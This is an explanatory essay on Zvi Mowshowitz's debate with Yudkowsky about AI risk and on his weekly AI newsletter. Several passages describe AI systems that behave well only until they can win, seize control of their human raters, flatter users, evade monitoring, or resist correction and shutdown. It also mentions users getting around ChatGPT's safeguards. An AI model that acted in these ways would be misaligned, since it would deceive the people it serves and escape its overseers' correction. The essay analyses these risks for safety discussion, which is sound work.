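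Mowshowitz acknowledged that this kind of loyalty tends to give way when people expect to die or think the result will be disastrous. His example was the film *Black Panther*, in which a challenger who plainly has no respect for the country's rules can take the throne under them, which raises the question of whether the king should accept this because the rules allow it. Mowshowitz thought that wanting both good outcomes and the survival of the procedure was "rather incoherent" underneath, and he had no doubt that existing methods would break down in an AGI.

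Another weakness of his human examples is that most people couldn't overrule the procedure if they tried. A president who refuses to leave has to deal with courts, police and an army. Nobody in the comments addressed his corrigibility argument directly, but one reader's answer about AIs and human law applies to it well. In that reader's scenario, AIs with goals of their own obey the law and trade with people for as long as they would lose a fight. Then one discovers a technology that can kill everyone, and its years of good behaviour turn out not to predict what it does next. To rely on Mowshowitz's argument, developers would need to know that an AI valued the procedure itself and wasn't simply too weak to break it.

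Training experiments bear on Yudkowsky's arithmetic comparison, though only indirectly. In *Teaching Claude Why*, a May 2026 study on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog*, researchers tested older Claude models for misbehaviour in fictional dilemmas. Training the models on similar cases improved their test scores but not the results of separate audits, which looks like the fragile special case Yudkowsky described. Training them to advise people facing ethical dilemmas was more encouraging, since their own misbehaviour in the test fell to about zero even though the situation was rather different.

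These models were far weaker than the systems he was writing about, and Lindsey reports that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". We can't tell from either finding whether an AI would accept shutdown when it had the power to refuse.

Yudkowsky saw one alternative to corrigibility: giving an AI such good goals that nobody would need to correct it. In his version, coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), the AI would pursue what humanity would want if people knew more and had thought longer. He considered CEV far too complicated to get right on the first try.

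Mowshowitz was even more pessimistic about CEV than Yudkowsky, who, as Mowshowitz understood him, thought it would work if somebody managed to implement it. Mowshowitz expected the outcome to be worth nothing even then, and doubted that the idea worked in theory, at least as people then described it. He said the details were beyond the scope of his post and probably beyond his depth, so there is no argument to assess. His two positions do fit together, though, because anyone who doubts that a description of human values can be good enough has more reason to want an AI that people can still correct.

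### Training on human ratings

Developers commonly train AI systems on human ratings of the systems' answers. Yudkowsky objected that raters make predictable mistakes and that an AI can fool them. He concluded that an AGI could also take control of whatever produces the ratings, and that an AGI which perfectly maximised its ratings would kill the raters.

Mowshowitz thought this went too far. An AGI that puts chips in its raters' heads is plainly lethal, but he thought the argument about predictable mistakes described a milder case, an AGI that tells people what they like to hear and sometimes prefers a pleasing wrong answer to a correct one. He wrote that politicians do this too, and that people often survive their decisions.

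Suppose an AGI matched exactly the ratings that a realistic team of people would give each individual answer, and had no training in planning ahead to get better ratings later. Mowshowitz made the fairly bold claim that he or Yudkowsky could probably use it to carry out a pivotal act without killing a billion people, because they would know about its bias and could avoid relying on it where flattery would be fatal.

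The condition about individual answers is crucial because an AGI that seeks a high rating only for its present answer has no reason to spend months gaining control over its raters. But Mowshowitz assumed that someone had already built a system with exactly this limited aim, and building one is a large part of the alignment problem. He said he was imagining every other problem solved.

A reader answered that politicians haven't killed everyone because they act slowly enough for others to respond, elections force them to care what people think, and their behaviour is fairly predictable and open to scrutiny. The reader added that politicians still kill a great many people. An AGI might lack all these restraints. Mowshowitz's example is therefore safest when it works slowly and under supervision, which is hard to combine with a pivotal act that has to happen before rivals catch up.

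Flattery has since turned out to be a real problem. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, because it agreed with and praised users too readily. The company had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to its training, and concluded that this had weakened the signals that kept flattery in check. This was the systematic error Yudkowsky had described, but harmless enough that OpenAI could correct it. It was also the kind of survivable failure Mowshowitz expected, though it met the reader's conditions for survival, since the flattery was obvious and the company had time to restore the old version.

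Researchers have also worked on both parts of Mowshowitz's example, the bias and the long-term scheming. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* lists two papers from Google DeepMind. One uses consistency training, which reduces flattery by teaching a model to give the same answer whether or not a prompt contains irrelevant cues such as the user's opinion. The other describes MONA, a method that trains a system to seek approval for each step instead of a reward at the end. The system then has less to gain from a scheme whose benefits come only later, which is close to the condition Mowshowitz set.

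Approving each step still protects people only if they can tell a bad step from a good one. If an AI learns to satisfy its checkers, its remaining errors will tend to be the ones they miss. This would weaken Mowshowitz's argument about Tao as well. A bad proof is much less likely to get past Lean, but most decisions have no equivalent of Lean. According to *Returning to ARC*, an essay on alignment research, even people who are optimistic about monitoring and control usually expect them to fail eventually. They would fail once people who can't trust the AI's advice are unable to recognise malicious behaviour even when someone points it out. Nobody knows when that will happen, and according to the essay, all of these methods could plausibly fail before AI is broadly superhuman.

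## From one commissioned response to a weekly series

### Whether safety work does harm

In June 2022 Mowshowitz had almost no advice on how to reduce the danger. He had asked people what they would change if they could direct the US president's policy. The only useful suggestion he got was to pay AI chip designers, or AI researchers if there was enough money, to design solar panels instead. He thought this was better than nothing but not a good answer.

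He was surer about what people should stop doing. If M7 was right and safety work mostly made AI more powerful, "growing the field" or raising awareness would probably do harm too, unless it brought in people who understood how hard the problem was or who would try to stop or slow AGI.

Part of his reasoning was that in AGI safety, nobody learns from a failed attempt until it is too late. In most fields, an overconfident newcomer tries something, fails and learns from it, wasting some money at worst. Newcomers to AGI safety can instead spend years on research that has no chance of helping. Some speed up AI along the way. Others might solve an easier problem, mistake it for alignment and feel ready to switch on an AGI.

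He applied this to grants. He thought giving 25 people $200,000 each could be worse than doing nothing, while giving the same $5 million to one promising genius might at least do no harm, because the donor would choose someone who understood the problem and would pay close attention to that person. But a genius who starts thinking about AGI may also have very good ideas for making it more powerful. Mowshowitz called this the real crux and said he didn't know which side was right.

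One reader objected that the effect of recruitment depends on what the recruits would otherwise have done. Many would have gone into capabilities work, the reader argued, so moving them into safety slows AI down even if their safety research is worthless. Recruiting them does harm only if that research advances AI faster than their capabilities work would have. Another reader had found that ordinary people who understand the danger rarely try to do safety research. They offer to fetch coffee or write software for an organisation like MIRI, or they warn their friends and try to slow the industry down.

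The counter-reply was that bad research dilutes the field. Some newcomers would do good work if they met only MIRI's ideas, but not if they also met 10,000 people doing something easier under the same name. The first reader answered that if enough people joined, the number of good researchers could rise even as their share fell. The response was that mass recruitment draws in people who are less likely to understand the problem, and is hard to undo.

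Dilution would be a serious problem, but a different one from M7, because it would make the field worse at safety research without necessarily making AI arrive sooner. The discussion produced mainly two examples of M7, both companies. A reader asked when safety work had become harmful and suggested several dates, from the earliest warnings by Marvin Minsky and I. J. Good to the founding of OpenAI in 2015. The answer was that OpenAI had made the change visible and that the change had arguably begun with DeepMind. Mowshowitz thought the balance was probably negative even without the largest offenders, but he gave no examples of smaller ones, which he needed to support his claim about "most" safety efforts.

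He was just as unsure about his own part. He had largely come to believe that his comparative advantage lay in working on other problems that threatened civilisation, which he thought helped explain why the world looked so unlikely to survive AGI. At other times he wondered whether he should work on alignment directly, since he had made useful progress before on problems he had no business attempting. Near the end of the response, he mentioned the smaller job of writing further documents about AI risk. Somebody needed to do this, and he thought he might be "the least terrible solution" for some of them, since the work took both writing skill and an understanding of the problem.

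### Balsa Research and the year's review

Mowshowitz first turned to policy work, creating Balsa Research in 2022. This small non-profit does preparatory work for a few large policy changes. It began by seeking to repeal the Jones Act, which reserves shipping between US ports for American-built ships.

Two of his posts had led him towards it. In the more important one, he attacked the Foreign Dredge Act of 1906, which puts similar limits on the ships that deepen American harbours. In the other, his most-read post of the year, he argued that car-seat laws discourage people from having more children, because three seats rarely fit in an ordinary car. Balsa fits what he had said in June about making civilisation look more like one that survives, though neither subject has much to do with AI.

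He wrote very little about AI in the rest of 2022. His year-end review of his work discussed 18 posts, only three of them about AI. One was the June response. Another was about an AI that played the board game Diplomacy. Its builder disputed in the comments what Mowshowitz had written about its tactics. Mowshowitz added the builder's side to the post and later decided that he had held the AI to too high a standard. The third, from December, was about users getting around the safeguards on ChatGPT, OpenAI's new chatbot, almost as soon as it came out.

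The ChatGPT post was his second most-read of the year, while the June response was not in the top ten. He listed the response with eight other posts that he thought mattered in the long run. It was still the only post anyone had commissioned from him, and he thought the sponsors were probably right that it was a good use of his time. Writing it had clarified his thinking and that of a few people he discussed it with.

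But he thought the response needed an easier introduction. He was still dissatisfied that nobody had written a quick, simple explanation of why AGI would probably destroy everything of value. He wrote that ideally he would "most definitely" not be the one to write it, but that he might have to try.

Looking back on the year, Mowshowitz was most disappointed that so much of his writing was ephemeral. He wanted to write shorter posts, and he wanted them to last and build on one another, but it was hard to do both. One reader agreed and said he now mostly avoided the posts for the same reasons he avoided the news.

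The other lesson came from the ChatGPT post, which had gathered important developments from scattered places with relatively little effort. Nobody else was likely to write them all down, so he resolved to write more posts like it. He had covered the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in much the same way, setting out what he was confident had happened, then what people had said about it, and adding his own opinions. Two months later he used this method for AI, which set back his plan to write short, lasting posts.

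### The first weekly post

At the top of *AI #1: Sydney and Bing* (late February 2023), Mowshowitz listed the June response, the ChatGPT post and three other posts from the same winter as his recent writing on AI. The three were *Next Level Seinfeld*; a review of *M3GAN*, a January 2023 horror film about a robot doll; and *Escape Velocity from Bullshit Jobs*, published in January 2023 soon after New York City's schools banned ChatGPT.

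In that last post, which was about economics, Mowshowitz asked whether AI could free people from pointless office work, or whether institutions would just invent more of it. He imagined a tax authority that demands 100 pages of paperwork per employee, which takes ten hours to complete without AI and one hour with it. The authority might eventually ask for 500 pages of more complicated paperwork and use up the ten hours again, but he guessed that this would take at least a decade, and better AI would have arrived by then. People would therefore escape only if AI improved faster than the paperwork grew. He was "deeply skeptical" of claims that it would improve that quickly, though he couldn't rule it out.

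Microsoft's new chatbot for its search engine, Bing, turned this occasional interest into a series. Users found that the chatbot, which they often called by its internal codename, Sydney, could become hostile. When one user asked where a film was showing, it insisted that the year was 2022 and told him that he had "not been a good user". It told a *New York Times* reporter that it loved him and that he wasn't happy in his marriage. Mowshowitz had so many browser tabs open about it that he decided to write a roundup. Microsoft soon limited users to five messages per conversation and fifty a day.

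Mowshowitz did not treat the threats as evidence that the chatbot wanted to hurt anyone. He quoted the alignment researcher John Wentworth, who pointed out that a language model can produce the words "I'm thinking about ways to kill you" without planning anything. Microsoft's behaviour worried Mowshowitz more. The writer Gwern had suggested that the company, rushing to answer ChatGPT, trained an early version of OpenAI's next model on sample conversations and skipped the slower training on human ratings. Mowshowitz thought this was the most likely explanation. A reader later complained that neither Microsoft nor OpenAI had said what went wrong.

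Mowshowitz wanted the post to make sense to people who had never read LessWrong, and he apologised for the explanations to those who had. He told everyone to skip around. He left out most things that had not come to light that week, most technical material ("I am not so up to speed on that kind of thing"), and speculation about how people might build AGI. He described himself as an amateur who had to publish too quickly to get many corrections in advance. He would sometimes state his views without defending them, and he told readers who wanted depth that he was not their best source.

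The post was still very long. One reader on Substack compared Mowshowitz unfavourably with the epidemiologist Katelyn Jetelina, whose Covid newsletter had given up some precision to reach ordinary people. The reader thought AI risk needed someone like her, because "AI may take over" sounds absurd to someone trying to book a plumber or worrying about the price of eggs. The reader added that essays like this one were hard to share with friends without losing credibility. Mowshowitz had noticed this gap in December but had not yet filled it.

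### The June arguments in February

Mowshowitz called the last main part of the post "What Is To Be Done?" and hoped people wouldn't focus on it. Much of it comes from June. He argued that there was still no known viable plan, and that most people working on the problem were fooling themselves, because they meant to make AI safe but ended up making it more powerful or more exciting to investors. In his account, their concern that several companies were building AI without enough care led to the creation of another company. His main advice was to avoid harmful work, above all work on capabilities.

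He now had a clearer example of M7 than any in the June response. Earlier in the post he called Elon Musk's decision to create OpenAI the most damaging idea anyone had ever had about AI. In his account, Musk didn't trust Demis Hassabis of DeepMind with such a powerful technology and so set up a rival, which started the race that safety advocates had wanted to avoid. Mowshowitz was also unhappy that Anthropic planned to compete commercially in the name of safety and had hired a product team. A member of that team offered in the comments to meet people and talk, but didn't answer the criticism.

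OpenAI is a good example of an organisation founded partly for safety that went on to speed up AI, but it is much weaker evidence about someone who studies how a network works or writes about corrigibility. Mowshowitz allowed for this difference better in February than in June. He said some useful work existed, and approved of efforts to understand current systems as long as nobody had to build and sell a competitive model to pay for them. He also recommended private research into AI that people could understand from the start, and the security mindset he had credited Yudkowsky with teaching him.

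He thought he knew some fairly easy ways to reduce chatbots' false statements, but he followed his own rule in an odd way and decided not to describe them. He reasoned that sharing them would speed up AI if he was right and be pointless if he was wrong. That reasoning would forbid almost any technical suggestion about AI, including many that would make it safer. It is also hard to reconcile with a newsletter that tells readers each week what AI can do for them. The newsletter could also make people more excited about AI, which he had warned against in the same post where he withheld his methods.

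One commenter argued that delay has victims too, because a controllable AGI might cure ageing and disease, and people would die waiting for it. The commenter put these deaths at 1.6% of humanity per year, later admitted the number was wrong, and said the argument still held. Another replied that the right choice depends entirely on how likely people are to lose control of AGI. If that is unlikely, delay kills people for little benefit, but if it is likely, a few years' deaths are the smaller loss. A third point was that delay helps mainly if somebody uses the time to make AI safer, and Mowshowitz had just said that most of the people trying to do that were making things worse. He still thought a slower pace improved the odds.

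Mowshowitz left the two-year time limit, the June argument he had found least convincing, out of his February list of basic points about AI risk. He warned more generally that the more groups race to build AI, the more likely one of them is to make the fatal mistake. His earlier objection doesn't apply to this warning, which doesn't depend on a particular number of years. Microsoft had also just shown how a race affects judgement: less than three months after ChatGPT came out, it released a chatbot that was plainly not ready.

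Bing gave Mowshowitz one reason for hope that he had not had in June. A reader of the June response had wondered whether a disaster caused by a weaker AI might persuade people to stop in time. Mowshowitz now thought Bing might serve as a "fire alarm", since it was strange enough to frighten people but too weak to do serious damage. But he could also imagine companies adding precautions that hid the warning signs and convinced everyone that things were fine.

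The rest of his advice resembled the case for Balsa. He argued that people who can't afford a home or imagine raising a family will take whatever job pays best and justify it to themselves. Academics who must constantly show small advances to win grants won't attempt the hardest problems. Building houses and improving the economy would therefore help people think better about AI and cooperate better on it, and would be worth doing even if AGI never came. Mowshowitz admitted that this matters less the sooner AGI arrives, though he thought public attitudes could change within a few years.

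### One document or one week

In June, Mowshowitz needed to understand only one author, and readers could compare each of his verdicts with the original. In February, his topics came from the week's news, which he sorted under headings such as "Mundane Utility", "They Took Our Jobs!" and "Bad 'AI Safety' Don't-Kill-Everyone-ism Takes Ho!". He put a trick that let strong human players beat a leading Go program under "In Other AI News This Week", next to an American declaration on military AI.

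The weekly format is easier to enter, since someone interested only in jobs can read just about those. It also lets Mowshowitz test his general beliefs against new events every week, which he could not do in a reply to a single essay. But it leaves little room to argue for those beliefs. He put his view of the danger into a list of short assertions and sent readers elsewhere for the reasoning, including to Yudkowsky's list. The February list left out most of his June doubts, including his mild optimism about corrigibility and his view that someone might yet find an easier pivotal act.

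Roundups also go out of date faster. In 2023 Mowshowitz put the June response on a list of 11 AI posts that he still recommended. When he revised the list in 2026, he wrote that several of the others were out of date, such as those on an American executive order, Google's first Gemini model and the program AutoGPT. He did not say this of the June response. He thought many sections of the weekly posts were still relevant, but someone would have to go through them all to find out which.

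### The series in late 2026

Mowshowitz published number 197 of the series on 3 December 2026, roughly 197 weeks after the first, so he has hardly missed a week. He usually writes about five posts a week, all free. The contents list of *AI #193* (Mowshowitz, 2026) still includes the original heading "They Took Our Jobs", and the original "Mundane Utility" section has become two, one for what language models can do and one for what they can't.

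Mowshowitz now writes about his pace, too. On 19 November, he announced in *AI #195* (Mowshowitz, 2026) that he was finally taking "a real vacation day", with posts already queued for the weekend. Two weeks later, in *AI #197* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he was working seven days a week again and still behind.

In 2022 his subscription income was low and flat, and his readership grew slowly. He has since become a regular guest on podcasts. The Cognitive Revolution's *Pick Your Poison*, from his eleventh appearance on the programme, describes his blog as "the closest thing the field has to a running chronicle". 80,000 Hours' *Zvi Mowshowitz on sleeping on sleeper agents* spends more than half an hour on whether people worried about AI risk should work at AI laboratories, the practical question behind M7. In *AI #196* (Mowshowitz, 2026) he gave thanks that people trusted him to distribute "remarkably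 large amounts of money" to causes he believed in, though in June 2022 he had doubted that most such money did any good.

He now calls himself a journalist, though one with gentler rules than most. Sources can ask him to keep something confidential after they have said it, as long as he hasn't published it. He says he can't fully check everything at the speed he works, and asks readers to point out mistakes so he can correct them. He still accepts commissions for posts. He charges $1,000 an hour, or $500 for some non-commercial projects, and can generally write a post in three hours if he already knows what he wants to say. He refuses jobs he thinks would do more harm than good.

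He also still writes long answers to single works, which he now publishes separately and links from the weekly post. In early November 2026 he answered *Against SURA*, by the blogger Scott Alexander, calling it "Deeply Confused" in the title of his post. On 20 November he published another answer, to a podcast interview with Paul Christiano, who had also replied to Yudkowsky's list in 2022. Christiano had gone on the podcast to warn about how quickly AI might now advance. Mowshowitz thought that, if trends continued and nobody slowed down, AI able to do all remote work or overthrow governments might or might not arrive within a year.
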